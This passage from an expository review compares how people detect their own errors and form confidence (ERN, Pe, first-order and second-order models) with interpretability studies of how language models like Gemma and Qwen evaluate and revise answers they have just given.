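Suppose an early burst of noise raises the activity of the wrong response to 0.8 while the right one is at 0.1. Their product, the model's measure of conflict, is 0.08, and the hand starts to move. But the brain is still processing the stimulus, and this now strengthens the right response. A moment later both responses might be at 0.6, which raises the product to 0.36. When the right response reaches 0.9 and the wrong one drops to 0.1, the product falls back to 0.09. After a correct choice, further processing strengthens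 the response the person has already made, so there is little conflict after the movement. A burst of conflict just after a response is therefore a sign of an error, even though no part of the system compares the response with a stored correct answer. In the model, this burst produces the ERN.

The conflict explanation relies on the same late evidence as Resulaj and colleagues' account of changes of mind. But conflict depends on how strongly both responses are active at once, while a change of mind depends on which response the evidence ends up favouring.

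If this is right, people should mostly detect errors they make before they have finished processing the stimulus. Murphy and colleagues found such a pattern. The median reaction time was 457 milliseconds for errors that people then reported, 511 for correct presses and 543 for errors they missed. The slow brain rhythm over the front of the head, which many researchers treat as a sign of conflict, also rose sharply around the time of the reported errors. After missed errors, it followed the same course as after correct presses.

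This rhythm began to differ between reported and missed errors up to 120 milliseconds before the wrong press. That figure is imprecise, because one cycle of the rhythm lasts at least 140 milliseconds. The same recordings also pose a difficulty for the conflict model, because the ERN did not differ between reported and missed errors. If conflict both produces the ERN and triggers detection, the ERN should differ between them.

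Scalp electrodes record the combined activity of many neurons, so they can't show whether individual cells respond to errors. In *Single-Neuron Correlates of Error Monitoring and Post-Error Adjustments in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (2019), Fu and colleagues recorded from single neurons in people with epilepsy as they named the ink colour of colour words. Some neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex and the pre-supplementary motor area changed their firing after errors, before the patients received feedback. The response appeared about 50 milliseconds earlier in the pre-supplementary motor area than in the anterior cingulate cortex, and its strength on individual trials was related to the size of the error-related negativity (ERN) measured inside the brain.

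Recordings from animals also link such neurons to confidence. Desender and colleagues cite work in which the firing of frontal neurons reflected whether a decision was correct, after the decision but before feedback. The activity of other neurons predicted whether an animal would decline a gamble on its choice or how long it would wait for a delayed reward. Researchers use both behaviours as substitutes for a confidence rating. These recordings show that single cells carry information about errors, but not that people or animals need those cells to recognise an error.

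### Confidence and error detection in the same signal

For decades, separate groups of researchers studied error detection and confidence. Error researchers usually asked for a yes or no, while confidence researchers offered a graded scale that often went no lower than "guessing". A participant who was sure they had made a mistake couldn't report that on such a scale.

Boldt and Yeung (2015), in *Shared neural markers of decision confidence and error detection*, measured confidence and error detection on one scale while recording brain activity from the scalp. Participants saw two groups of dots and decided which had more. After every choice they picked one of six ratings, from "certainly wrong" through "maybe wrong" and "maybe correct" to "certainly correct". The task's difficulty is easy to control. In another experiment with it, Boldt found that people erred on 4.4% of trials when the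 groups differed by 20 dots and on 39.9% when they differed by two. People also judged their own accuracy as well with two ratings as with six, which suggests that the finer scale does not require a different kind of judgement.

The Pe shrank step by step as confidence rose, whether or not the choice was correct, and was largest when people were certain they had been wrong. If it had tracked uncertainty, it would have been largest in the middle of the scale, where people were least sure whether they had been right.

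Boldt and Yeung then trained a classifier to distinguish errors from correct choices by the pattern of voltages across the scalp. When they applied it to correct choices alone, its output predicted how confident people were, including small differences among choices they were fairly sure of. The neural pattern that separates errors from correct choices therefore also varies with people's confidence.

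Later work supports the overlap but complicates the idea of a single signal. *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on errors in a visual task predicted people's confidence when they compared the pitch of two sounds. The shared pattern is therefore probably not specific to one kind of stimulus. It could still be partly a reaction to suspecting an error, such as surprise, rather than the evidence people base their judgement on. Desender and colleagues note that errors and unexpected events produce similar brain responses.

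The link between the Pe and confidence is also less clear at the top of the confidence scale than at the bottom. Boldt and Yeung measured the Pe between 250 and 350 milliseconds after the response and found it about equal for "probably correct" and "certainly correct" ratings. A reanalysis from 300 to 500 milliseconds did find a difference, but Desender and colleagues warn against relying on a window that researchers chose after seeing the data. Measuring the wave relative to the voltage just before the response can also create a false difference after it, if that voltage already varies with confidence. Experiments that avoid this problem have not always found a relation between the Pe and confidence in correct choices.

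Rausch (2020) points out in *Distinct EEG correlates of confidence and error monitoring* that the ERN did not track graded confidence from trial to trial in Boldt and Yeung's experiment. An earlier experiment with a different task had found a link. If one mechanism produced everything from the first error response to the final rating, both the ERN and the later wave should track confidence. The evidence for a shared mechanism therefore mainly concerns the later stage.

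### Why the deciding signal cannot expose its own error

The simplest theory of confidence is the first-order account, in which people judge their confidence from the same signal that produced their choice. A little algebra shows that this account can't explain why people report their own errors.

Fleming and Daw consider two equally likely states of the world, d = +1 (say, dots drifting right) and d = −1 (dots drifting left). On each trial the person receives a noisy signal, drawn from a bell curve centred on the true state:

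X_act ~ N(d, σ²)

The person chooses +1 if X_act is above zero and −1 otherwise. Bayes' rule, which converts the likelihood of a signal under each state into the probability of each state, gives

P(d = +1 | X_act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X_act/σ²))

The probability of +1 is 0.5 when X_act is zero and higher when X_act is positive, which is also when the person chooses +1. When X_act is negative, the person chooses −1, and the probability of −1 is above 0.5. Confidence in the chosen option can therefore never fall below 50%. Suppose the dots drift left, σ is 1, and noise produces a signal of +0.5. The person answers "right" with 73% confidence, and the signal will still support that wrong answer however long they examine it.

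The argument assumes that people choose the more probable option. Someone paid extra to answer "left" might do so while thinking it only 40% likely, but they would be gambling deliberately, not discovering a mistake. With more than two options, the chosen one is still at least as probable as any other. Log-probability confidence in a language model has a similar limit because, as Kumaran and colleagues observe, greedy decoding selects the answer that this measure already favours.

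Low confidence after errors is not enough to refute the first-order account. As the evidence becomes stronger, people typically become more confident in their correct choices and less confident in their errors. Confidence based only on the signal that determined the choice produces the same pattern, without separate error monitoring. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the average signal is 0.5 on the correct side of zero, the signals that cause errors lie an average of 0.64 on the wrong side. If the average signal is 2, they lie an average of only 0.37 on the wrong side. Noise has to overcome a stronger signal to cause an error, and it rarely overshoots by much, so confidence in those errors is lower.

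A clearer sign is confidence below 50%, as in Boldt and Yeung's "certainly wrong" ratings. Another is a ratio of meta-d′ to d′ above 1, meaning that confidence contains more information about correctness than the choice did. A first-order model can't produce such ratios, yet Fleming and Daw find them in many participants in data pooled from several experiments. Estimation error could explain some of these high ratios, but not why people press a button to report a mistake.

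### A second signal that takes the choice into account

Fleming and Daw's second-order account adds another signal, X_conf, on which the person bases confidence. It is related to the deciding signal but not identical to it. Both are centred on the true state, with noise of their own:

(X_act, X_conf) ~ N(d, Σ)

Σ contains the variance of each signal, σ_act² and σ_conf², and their covariance, ρσ_actσ_conf. The correlation ρ determines how much noise the signals share. If ρ is 1 and the variances are equal, the two signals are identical and the account reduces to the first-order one.

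The person doesn't have direct access to X_act when judging confidence. What remains of it is the choice, a, which reveals whether X_act was above or below zero. Confidence combines this with X_conf:

confidence = P(d = a | X_conf, a)

With equally likely states, Bayes' rule gives

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(X_conf | d) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each state by the sum for both states makes the probabilities add up to 1. P(X_conf | d) is how likely the confidence signal is in each state. P(a | X_conf, d) is how likely the person was to make this choice, given that state and the confidence signal.

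Take unit variances and a correlation of 0.6. The person has chosen +1, but X_conf is −1. For each state, the deciding signal has an expected value of

d + 0.6 × (X_conf − d)

and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. The chance of choosing +1 is the chance that this signal was above zero.

| | If d = +1 | If d = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood of X_conf = −1 | 0.135 | 1 |
| Expected value of X_act | −0.2 | −1 |
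| Probability of choosing +1 | 0.401 | 0.106 |
| Likelihood × probability | 0.054 | 0.106 |

Confidence is 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.106), or about 0.34. The person now thinks the choice was probably wrong and has detected an error. If the calculation left out the choice, the probability of +1 would be 0.135 / 1.135, or about 0.12. The choice of +1 is evidence for +1 because, even given the contrary confidence signal, the person is almost four times as likely to choose +1 when it is true as when it is false.

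In the second-order account, people treat their own choice as evidence about the right answer, like the report of a fairly reliable witness whose view they can't fully inspect. If the dots looked leftward to you but a colleague with good eyesight said they went right, you would move some way towards the colleague's answer.

As a result, a slight disagreement between the signals is not enough to produce an error report. If X_conf is exactly zero, confidence in the example is 0.69, even though the signal favours neither state. Confidence drops below 0.5 only when X_conf is below about −0.54. Over many trials with these settings, that happens after about 30% of errors and 3% of correct choices. A higher correlation makes such disagreements rarer, because noise that pushes one signal towards the wrong state then tends to push the other the same way.

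The calculation also depends on what people believe about their own reliability. Suppose the person in the example thinks the noise in the deciding signal has a standard deviation of 0.5, when it is really 1. The person then treats the choice as much stronger evidence, and the same X_conf of −1 yields a confidence of about 95%. The person misses the error, even though the contrary signal is as strong as before. Fleming and Daw show that such mistaken beliefs can produce overconfidence or underconfidence even when the signals do not change.

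### Accumulation after the choice as a rival

The strongest rival is the continued accumulation that also explains changes of mind, which needs no separate evaluation. In its simplest form, the person adds the new evidence to the old:

X_conf = X_act + X_new

Suppose X_act was +0.5, so the person chose +1 with 73% confidence. New evidence of −1.5 then brings the total to −1. If the new evidence has the same variance as the old and its noise is independent, the probability that +1 was correct falls to 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.12, so the person detects the error.

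Knowing the choice does not change this figure. The choice was determined by X_act, which the total already includes, so it adds no information about the dots. In the second-order example, by contrast, the choice moved confidence from 0.12 to 0.34. Fleming and Daw's comparison of the three accounts comes down to this difference:

| | First-order | Continued accumulation | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
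| Stronger evidence lowers confidence in errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence can fall below 50% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Making a choice affects confidence | No | No | Yes |

The lower right part of the table holds only if accumulation is perfect. If some of the early evidence fades, or the brain reads the total with added noise, the choice preserves some of the lost information and becomes informative again. Someone who remembers choosing "right" but has forgotten why still has a reason to think the dots moved right. Accumulation with forgetting is therefore a case of the second-order account, which makes the accumulation and second-order accounts harder to separate in practice.

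Desender and colleagues defend a broader version of the accumulation account. They propose that after a choice, the brain can start accumulating evidence on a new question, whether the choice was wrong. This evidence could come from what remains of the stimulus in short-term memory, response conflict, bodily signals, the time the decision took, or facts that come to mind later. A single threshold on this evidence would produce an error report, and several would produce graded confidence ratings. In their simulations, this process detected errors as well as a simple continuation of the first decision did, even when it was sensitive only to evidence against the choice.

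This version explains why the Pe grows after errors that people detect and stays small after correct choices. It is also harder to test, because almost any source of information can serve as an input. If those inputs include signals that played no part in the choice, this version shares much of what distinguishes the second-order account. The remaining dispute is over whether people use their own choice as evidence, and whether the later process is separate from the one that made the choice.

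### Evidence on the role of the choice

If people's choices give them information about their own accuracy, they should judge that accuracy better after choosing than before. Fleming and Daw's simulations predict that confidence ratings given after a choice will separate right from wrong answers better than ratings given before it, and will be lower on average. Fleming and Daw tested this against published data from people who judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Those who decided before rating their confidence distinguished their right and wrong answers better than those who rated first. Their confidence was also lower, but not significantly.

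*Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports two further experiments in which people judged their own decisions better when they had information about their response. This improvement supports the second-order account, but making a choice also takes time, and more evidence could accumulate during that time. A fall in average confidence would help to rule out this explanation, but it occurred in only one of the two experiments. Another possible explanation is that people who rate their confidence first may already have decided privately.

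A more direct approach is to disturb the brain's representation of the response. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) did this with magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Each side of this area mainly controls the opposite hand. Seventeen people decided which of two noisy patches contained faint stripes, answering with the left hand for one patch and the right hand for the other, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers delivered a single pulse either 100 milliseconds after the patches appeared or immediately after the response, targeting the side that controlled either the responding hand or the other hand.

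The pulses had no effect on accuracy. But when a pulse targeted the hand that had not responded, the gap in confidence between correct and wrong choices became smaller, whether the pulse came before or after the response. In another 17 people, pulses to the primary motor cortex, which is more closely tied to movement, did not have this effect.

Pulses near the front of the brain might also have shifted attention to one side of the screen. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 18 people and a single central patch, whose stripes were horizontal or vertical. The gap in confidence shrank again. According to the fitted estimates, a pulse aimed at the unused hand mainly raised confidence after errors in the first experiment, but mainly lowered confidence after correct choices in the second, by about 0.2 points on the four-point scale.

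These experiments are good evidence that information related to the response contributes to confidence in what people saw, but they are less decisive about how. The pulse could have distorted what people inferred from their own action, as the second-order account suggests. It could equally have strengthened the evidence for the unchosen response in motor circuits where evidence was still accumulating. Fleming and colleagues consider this second possibility and also a third, that the pulse only made the confidence ratings noisier. Noise would bring high and low ratings closer together, much as in the data.

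If the brain keeps accumulating evidence after a choice, confidence should become more accurate when people wait longer before rating it. Desender and colleagues cite evidence that it does. Boldt, however, found no improvement when she delayed the rating in the dot-counting task. Her participants rated faster after a longer wait, so they had probably made up their minds early and used the remaining time to prepare their answer. Extra accumulation would in any case help only while the brain still has useful information to process.

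Other findings suggest that making a decision and evaluating it are at least partly separate processes in the brain. Fleming and Daw cite patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex who performed normally on a visual task but whose confidence matched their accuracy less well. In *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* (Balsdon, Mamassian and Wyart, 2021), people doing a long task tended to commit to a decision early but kept watching the evidence to judge their confidence. After they committed, the brain's representation of the evidence for the decision weakened, while a distinct representation was associated with confidence.

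This is hard to reconcile with a single running total that continues unchanged. It fits Desender and colleagues' proposal that a new accumulation of evidence begins after the choice. Damage that affects only confidence also fits the proposal, because it could cut off one of the inputs to that later accumulation.

In 2021, Desender and colleagues proposed an experiment that would at least distinguish whether the brain simply continues the first decision after a choice or starts gathering evidence of an error. Researchers would keep the dots on the screen after the choice, ask for a confidence rating a little later, and record the voltage over the top and back of the head. If the brain continues the first decision, the voltage should rise with strong new evidence in either direction. If it switches to looking for an error, the voltage should rise only when the new dots contradict the choice.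 At the time, they knew of nobody who had run the experiment.

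## How language models evaluate an answer they have just given

Researchers can replace a language model's internal activity after one answer with its activity after another, which they cannot do with a human brain. A group at Google DeepMind has used this to study what happens in a model just after it answers. In a study of verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues traced the source of a model's stated confidence. In a study of error detection, they tested whether the same internal state lets a model reject a wrong answer and find a better one. They conclude that language models have a second-order architecture, in which a partly independent evaluation of the answer produces confidence. The experiments give good evidence that a model evaluates its answer before anyone asks it to, but it is much less clear how separate this evaluation is from the process that produced the answer.

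### From the answer to the stated rating

A model could work out its confidence in an answer only when someone asks, by looking back at the question and the answer. Or it could evaluate the answer as soon as it finishes answering, store the result and retrieve it on request. To find out which of these happens, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions without writing out any reasoning. They then showed it each question and answer again and asked it to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model produces its rating from the last token of this request, which is called the rating position.

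Steering at the post-answer position changed Gemma's ratings. Gemma had not yet read the request for a rating at that position, so some of the evaluation must already exist by then. The researchers obtained the steering direction by comparing the 25 answers that Gemma had rated highest with the 25 it had rated lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Steering worked best at layers 21 to 25 at the post-answer position and at layers 30 to 35 at the rating position, which is consistent with information moving from the first position to the second.

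In the patching experiment, the researchers blanked out 200 answers in which Gemma had been confident, and its confidence ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the undamaged state at the post-answer position at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none. Restoring the state at the rating position recovered almost all of it at later layers, as expected, because that state directly produces the rating. The post-answer state can therefore partly restore the rating by itself, but since it recovered only 24% of the lost confidence, much of the information may reach the rating by other routes.

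Overwriting the post-answer state with an average partly disrupted the ratings, which suggests that the model normally uses that state to produce them. Swapping states between answers gave more specific results. A state from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-rated one. The researchers matched the questions and answers for length, so the post-answer position carries information about confidence as well as about the content of the answer. However, a swapped state could lower the rating by signaling either a poor answer or a hard question, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

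To trace the route, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens so that information could not pass directly from one to the other. They did this 12 layers at a time, using 500 questions and a short prompt for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Position that reads | What it could no longer read | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating position | Question and answer | About 10% | None |
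| Rating position | Post-answer position | About 21% | 30 to 36 |
| Post-answer position | Answer | About 20% | 22 to 28 |

About 10% of ratings also changed when the researchers blocked access to the token after the post-answer position, so the first row shows no more than the general disturbance that blocking causes. The rating position makes little direct use of the question and answer. It gets information from the post-answer position, which got it from the answer several layers earlier.

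The information took a less direct route with the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the answer and the rating. Blocking the rating position from reading the post-answer position had no effect, probably because the tokens in between passed the information along. When the researchers stopped every later token from reading the last token of the answer, 50% of ratings changed. When they let only the post-answer position read it, 20% changed. When they repeated the test with the whole answer, the share fell from 70% to 40%, so a good deal of information also travels by other paths. Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the dominant mechanism but not the only one.

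They found much the same pattern with ratings from 0 to 100, with maths problems and multiple-choice questions, and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model. They also tested Mistral's Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. Restoring or swapping its post-answer state changed its ratings, but overwriting that state did not. Using linear probes, they found that information about confidence built up through the written reasoning and peaked at its last token, so the model could probably retrieve the information from there when producing its rating.

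### What the rating contains beyond token probabilities

On the simplest first-order account, a model's verbal confidence is a reading of the probabilities it gave its answer tokens. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with six summaries of those probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together, the summaries explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's confidence ratings. Activations at the post-answer position explained a further 38%. For comparison, Gemma's ratings from an earlier run with a slightly different prompt explained 40%.

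The 38% figure is an imperfect measure of what the model uses. It comes from layer 40, where the activations were most informative, whereas interventions at this position had their largest effects between layers 21 and 26. Some of the information the probe detects at layer 40 may play no part in the rating. The probe's input also contained thousands of numbers, many of which could reflect the topic or difficulty of the question.

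A different experiment targeted the token just before the answer. The model's state there produces the first word of the answer, so if confidence were a reading of the signal behind the choice, interfering with this state should change the rating. Steering, restoring and overwriting it all had no effect, though the same interventions at the post-answer position did. A probe at the earlier token explained about 20% of the variance in the ratings, against about 75% at the post-answer position. (The researchers set the probe's penalty on large weights differently here, which may be why 75% is so much higher than the earlier figure.)

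If the evaluation depends on the finished answer, models should judge themselves more accurately after answering than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this improvement in both closed and open models. It was generally modest, and largest on mathematical tasks. Solving a maths problem also gives the model more information, so part of the improvement on those tasks may come from the working and not from seeing the final answer.

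A model's stated confidence does not always reflect the information in its internal states about whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Linear probes on the same questions distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8. Uninformative stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model has no internal estimate.

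### Catching and correcting errors

In the study of error detection, Gemma's yes-or-no verdicts caught only about a third of its wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues wanted to know which signal determines whether the model catches a particular error.

Token probabilities were not lower for the errors that Gemma caught than for those it missed, although they should have been if its verdicts came from those probabilities. Among the 1,764 wrong answers, log-probability confidence predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.481, no better than chance. The verbal confidence Gemma had stated earlier reached 0.737. In another analysis in the same paper, the two figures were 0.530 and 0.703, which leads to the same conclusion.

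A linear probe at the post-answer position did far better than either. At layer 30, it predicted the verdicts on wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.958, before the model had processed the request for a verdict. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured "yes" over "no", but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. This difference is partly expected, because the researchers trained the probe on Gemma's verdicts. The result shows that the model's verdict is largely settled by the end of the answer, though that verdict may be wrong.

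Predicting which corrections will succeed is harder. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, neither its verbal confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted whether the new answer would be right. A probe at the post-answer position reached an AUROC of 0.614 on 856 replacements. Given one successful and one unsuccessful correction, it would pick out the successful one 61% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes whether it knows a better answer, though the effect is weak, at least for trivia.

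The interventions suggest that the evaluation starts in the answer and then moves to later tokens. When the researchers blanked out the answer and then restored its last token at layer 15, error detection recovered completely. Restoring the post-answer position produced a partial recovery that peaked at layer 30, and restoring the last token of the prompt produced a full recovery at layer 35. Overwriting the post-answer state alone did not disrupt Gemma's verdicts, although the same intervention had disrupted the model's ratings in the other study.

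The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,500 trivia questions. They also tested Gemma on the MNLI dataset, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral. They analysed only the 3,395 neutral cases, because Gemma hardly ever changed its answer in the others.

| | Gemma, trivia | Qwen, trivia | Gemma, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
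| Accuracy of first answer | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.4% |
| Accuracy of second answer | 79.2% | 63.2% | 66.1% |
| Wrong answers endorsed | 68% | 50% | 34% |
| d′ | 1.67 | 1.63 | 0.53 |
| Verdicts on wrong answers, predicted from verbal confidence (AUROC) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Verdicts on wrong answers, predicted by the probe (AUROC) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Success of corrections, predicted by the probe (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

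In all three cases, the post-answer state predicted the verdict much better than verbal confidence did. But the verdicts on sentence pairs were poor. Gemma endorsed fewer of its wrong answers mainly because it rejected more answers in general, including 45% of its right ones. The high figure for successful corrections on this task is also hard to compare with the figure for trivia, because a model that rejects one of three possible labels has only two left to choose from.

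A further difficulty is that more than half of Qwen's error detection survived when the answer was blanked out, with d′ falling only from 1.44 to 0.83. The same change reduced Gemma's d′ almost to zero, so Gemma's verdicts depended on what the answer said. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that Qwen was relying on the difficulty of the question, which was not blanked out. Similarly, someone who hears a hard question can say "you probably got that wrong" and often be right without checking the answer. Restoring Qwen's post-answer state recovered 70% of the part of d′ that did depend on the answer.

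The researchers tried to rule out this explanation for Gemma by having it answer each question 20 times with some randomness. They used the share of correct answers to measure how reliably the model knows the fact. The post-answer probe still improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer after they accounted for this share. They also report that the direction that predicts verdicts is almost perpendicular to the one that predicts reliable knowledge, but this is weak evidence because two random directions in a 5,376-dimensional space are nearly always almost perpendicular.

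### Wrong answers from another source

If error detection relies on something private to the model, such as a trace of how it produced the answer, detection should work best on the model's own answers. Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma on 1,929 questions, each with three wrong answers written by another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Wrong answer | Endorsed by Gemma | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 |
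| Plausible, from GPT-4o | 31% | 2.57 |
| Related but clearly wrong, from GPT-4o | 11% | 3.07 |
| From an unrelated subject, from GPT-4o | 2% | 5.08 |

Gemma detected other wrong answers more easily than its own. A probe trained on its verdicts about its own answers also predicted its verdicts about clearly wrong answers it had not given, with an AUROC of 0.84, so the two kinds of judgement probably share much of the same process. Gemma seems to have a general ability to check whether an answer fits a question, regardless of where the answer came from.

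However, the comparison doesn't show that writing an answer makes it harder to judge, because the two sets of wrong answers come from different questions. Gemma's own errors come from questions it could not answer, while GPT-4o's wrong answers cover all the questions, including the many that Gemma got right. When Gemma replaced one of GPT-4o's answers, its new answer was correct 83% to 89% of the time, compared with about a third of the time when it replaced one of its own errors. For example, a model that would have named Canberra as the capital of Australia can easily reject "Sydney". A fairer test would use only questions that Gemma had answered wrongly, and compare how it judges its own answers with how it judges other wrong answers that it finds equally plausible. It would also introduce both kinds of answer with the same wording, since the researchers introduced GPT-4o's answers as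 "The candidate's answer" but Gemma's answers in the main experiment as "Your answer".

General answer checking is compatible with a second-order account, because Fleming and Daw's equations also apply to judging someone else's choice. The experiment with GPT-4o's answers is instead evidence against the idea that a model detects its errors through privileged access to itself.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for such access. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. If a model has privileged knowledge about its own success, its own activations should give better predictions. Across all questions, they had little or no advantage. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model's difficulties help predict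 another's. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Qwen-3-32B showed the same overall trends.

The probes read activations at the end of the question, before the model had answered, so they measure whether its success can be predicted from its internal state, not how it evaluates a finished answer. One would expect a small advantage on facts if models differ in which facts they have stored, and this advantage gives no reason to think that models have much private insight into their own errors.

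### A separate evaluation or more of the same processing

Kumaran and colleagues' main theoretical argument is the familiar one that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors. This holds for a choice between two options but not for open trivia questions. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4, "Canberra" 0.35 and other cities the rest, so it answers "Sydney". If someone then asks whether that answer is correct, the same probabilities support a "no", because 0.4 is below one half. The model therefore doesn't need a second signal to reject its answer to an open question.

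A model that relied only on these probabilities would, on average, lose accuracy by changing its answer, because "Canberra" is still less likely than "Sydney". Gemma instead gained 3.7 percentage points, which suggests that it used further information. But the researchers had told Gemma to give its first answer without any reasoning, while its second answers often contained some, and this reasoning may have produced part of the gain. Requiring the second answer to follow the same restrictions would give a cleaner test.

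The finding that token probabilities did not predict which errors Gemma would catch is better evidence against the simple first-order account. The continued-accumulation account is harder to rule out, and Kumaran and colleagues compare only the first-order and second-order accounts. By the post-answer position, the model has run the question through its layers several more times, now together with the answer. These extra passes might retrieve more of what the model knows about Australia's capital, and so have the same effect as late evidence in people.

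They reply that evaluating an answer is a different operation from producing it. The model produces an answer by retrieving a fact from a cue, and evaluates it by checking whether it fits the question. Similarly, someone who cannot recall the capital of Australia may still know that it is not Sydney. They can also point to the null result at the token before the answer, because if verbal confidence continued the process that chose the answer, one might expect it to depend on the state that produced the answer.

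That null result is not decisive, because the answer was already in the prompt when the researchers interfered, so they could not change it. At later tokens, Gemma could still use the question and answer to retrieve the relevant facts again. The experiment shows that the rating does not depend on one particular state, but the model could use the same stored knowledge, and even the same parts of the network, both to answer and to rate its answer. Neither study identifies separate components for answering and evaluating.

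Pasting an answer back into a prompt recovers the model's original internal state only if all the text before it is the same, and in both studies the surrounding instructions were different. The researchers therefore measured Gemma's state as it read an earlier answer, which may differ from its state just after writing one.

A transformer's design almost qualifies it as "second-order" in Fleming and Daw's broad sense. The token it outputs becomes part of the text it reads next, but the final probabilities behind that token do not. Later processing can use the choice and the earlier layers' activations, but it lacks some of the information that settled the choice. Accumulation with forgetting is similar and also counts as second-order in the broad sense. The stronger claim, that models have a distinct process for evaluating answers, needs evidence that researchers can disrupt evaluation without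 disrupting answering, as damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex appears to do in people.

Models may well use both kinds of signal. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models that can process images to make simple choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured how much more strongly the models favoured one answer over the other when choosing. As the contrast became clearer, this margin grew when the model was right and generally shrank when it was wrong, as a first-order account predicts. The same pattern appeared when models compared the populations of two cities, although Qwen 2.5 7B was right only 62% of the time. It did not appear in more complex questions about blurred images. The researchers suggest that verbal confidence is a second stage that adds to this first-order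 signal without replacing it.

### The truth or the model's own verdict

A second signal is useful for detecting errors only if it carries information about correctness that the first one lacks. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, because a probe that appears to detect whether an answer is correct may instead be detecting whether the model judges it correct, and the two usually agree. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated them by examining right answers that a model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses.

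Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and questions about film actors, taking activations from the last token of each answer, before the request to judge it. For each model, Lu found the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones on one subject, then applied it to answers on the other subject that the model had misjudged. In all eight tests, this direction tended to score wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers the model had rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. A direction based on the model's own judgements predicted those judgements on the other subject in every test. The direction that Lu had isolated for correctness itself did worse than chance at picking out right answers in all eight.

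This result independently supports the finding that models judge an answer before anyone asks them to. It also shows that such a judgement can easily be mistaken for knowledge of the truth. But Lu chose cases in which the judgement was wrong, so whatever the model based it on must also have been misleading in those cases. The result therefore provides little evidence about how often the judgement is right in ordinary use. Lu also cautions that predicting a model's later judgement from its activations does not establish that the model has privileged access to itself.

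*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) poses a problem for the second-order account in particular. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, answered multiple-choice questions, stated their confidence and later decided whether to stand by each answer or withhold it. Verbal confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, Kumaran then removed the part of verbal confidence that log-probability confidence could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

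Kumaran found a similar imbalance in Gemma 4 31B, a newer and slightly larger model than the one in the first two studies. Activations at the post-answer position predicted whether the model would later keep its answer (AUROC of about 0.94) much better than whether the answer was correct (only about 0.66). These activations came before any text telling the model that it would have to decide whether to keep its answer.

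Gemma 3's verdicts on trivia point the other way. They had a d′ of 1.67, while log-probability confidence on the same questions had an AUROC of 0.76, which is equivalent to a d′ of about 1.0 if the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. This suggests that checking a finished answer gave Gemma information about correctness that its token probabilities lacked, although the assumption of equal widths may exaggerate the difference. A second look may reveal more on open questions than on multiple-choice questions, where the model has already seen all the alternatives. The choice of measure can also matter, since according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), verbal confidence can look better or worse than token probabilities for the same answers depending on how researchers compare them.

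## How language models revise an answer while reasoning

Gemma judged its trivia answers immediately, without writing anything first. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer, which gives the models much more room to reconsider. Partway through a maths problem, a model may reach an answer, write "wait", and continue for thousands of tokens. People can reverse a decision because the brain is still processing evidence when the hand starts to move. A transformer could do something comparable in the later layers that process a single token, or in the tokens it writes after a provisional answer.

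### Reversals between layers

Researchers use a technique called the logit lens to convert the residual stream into token probabilities after every layer, not just the last, and see which token is most probable at that stage. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that the technique reveals what information a layer contains, which may differ from what the model will output or what later layers use.

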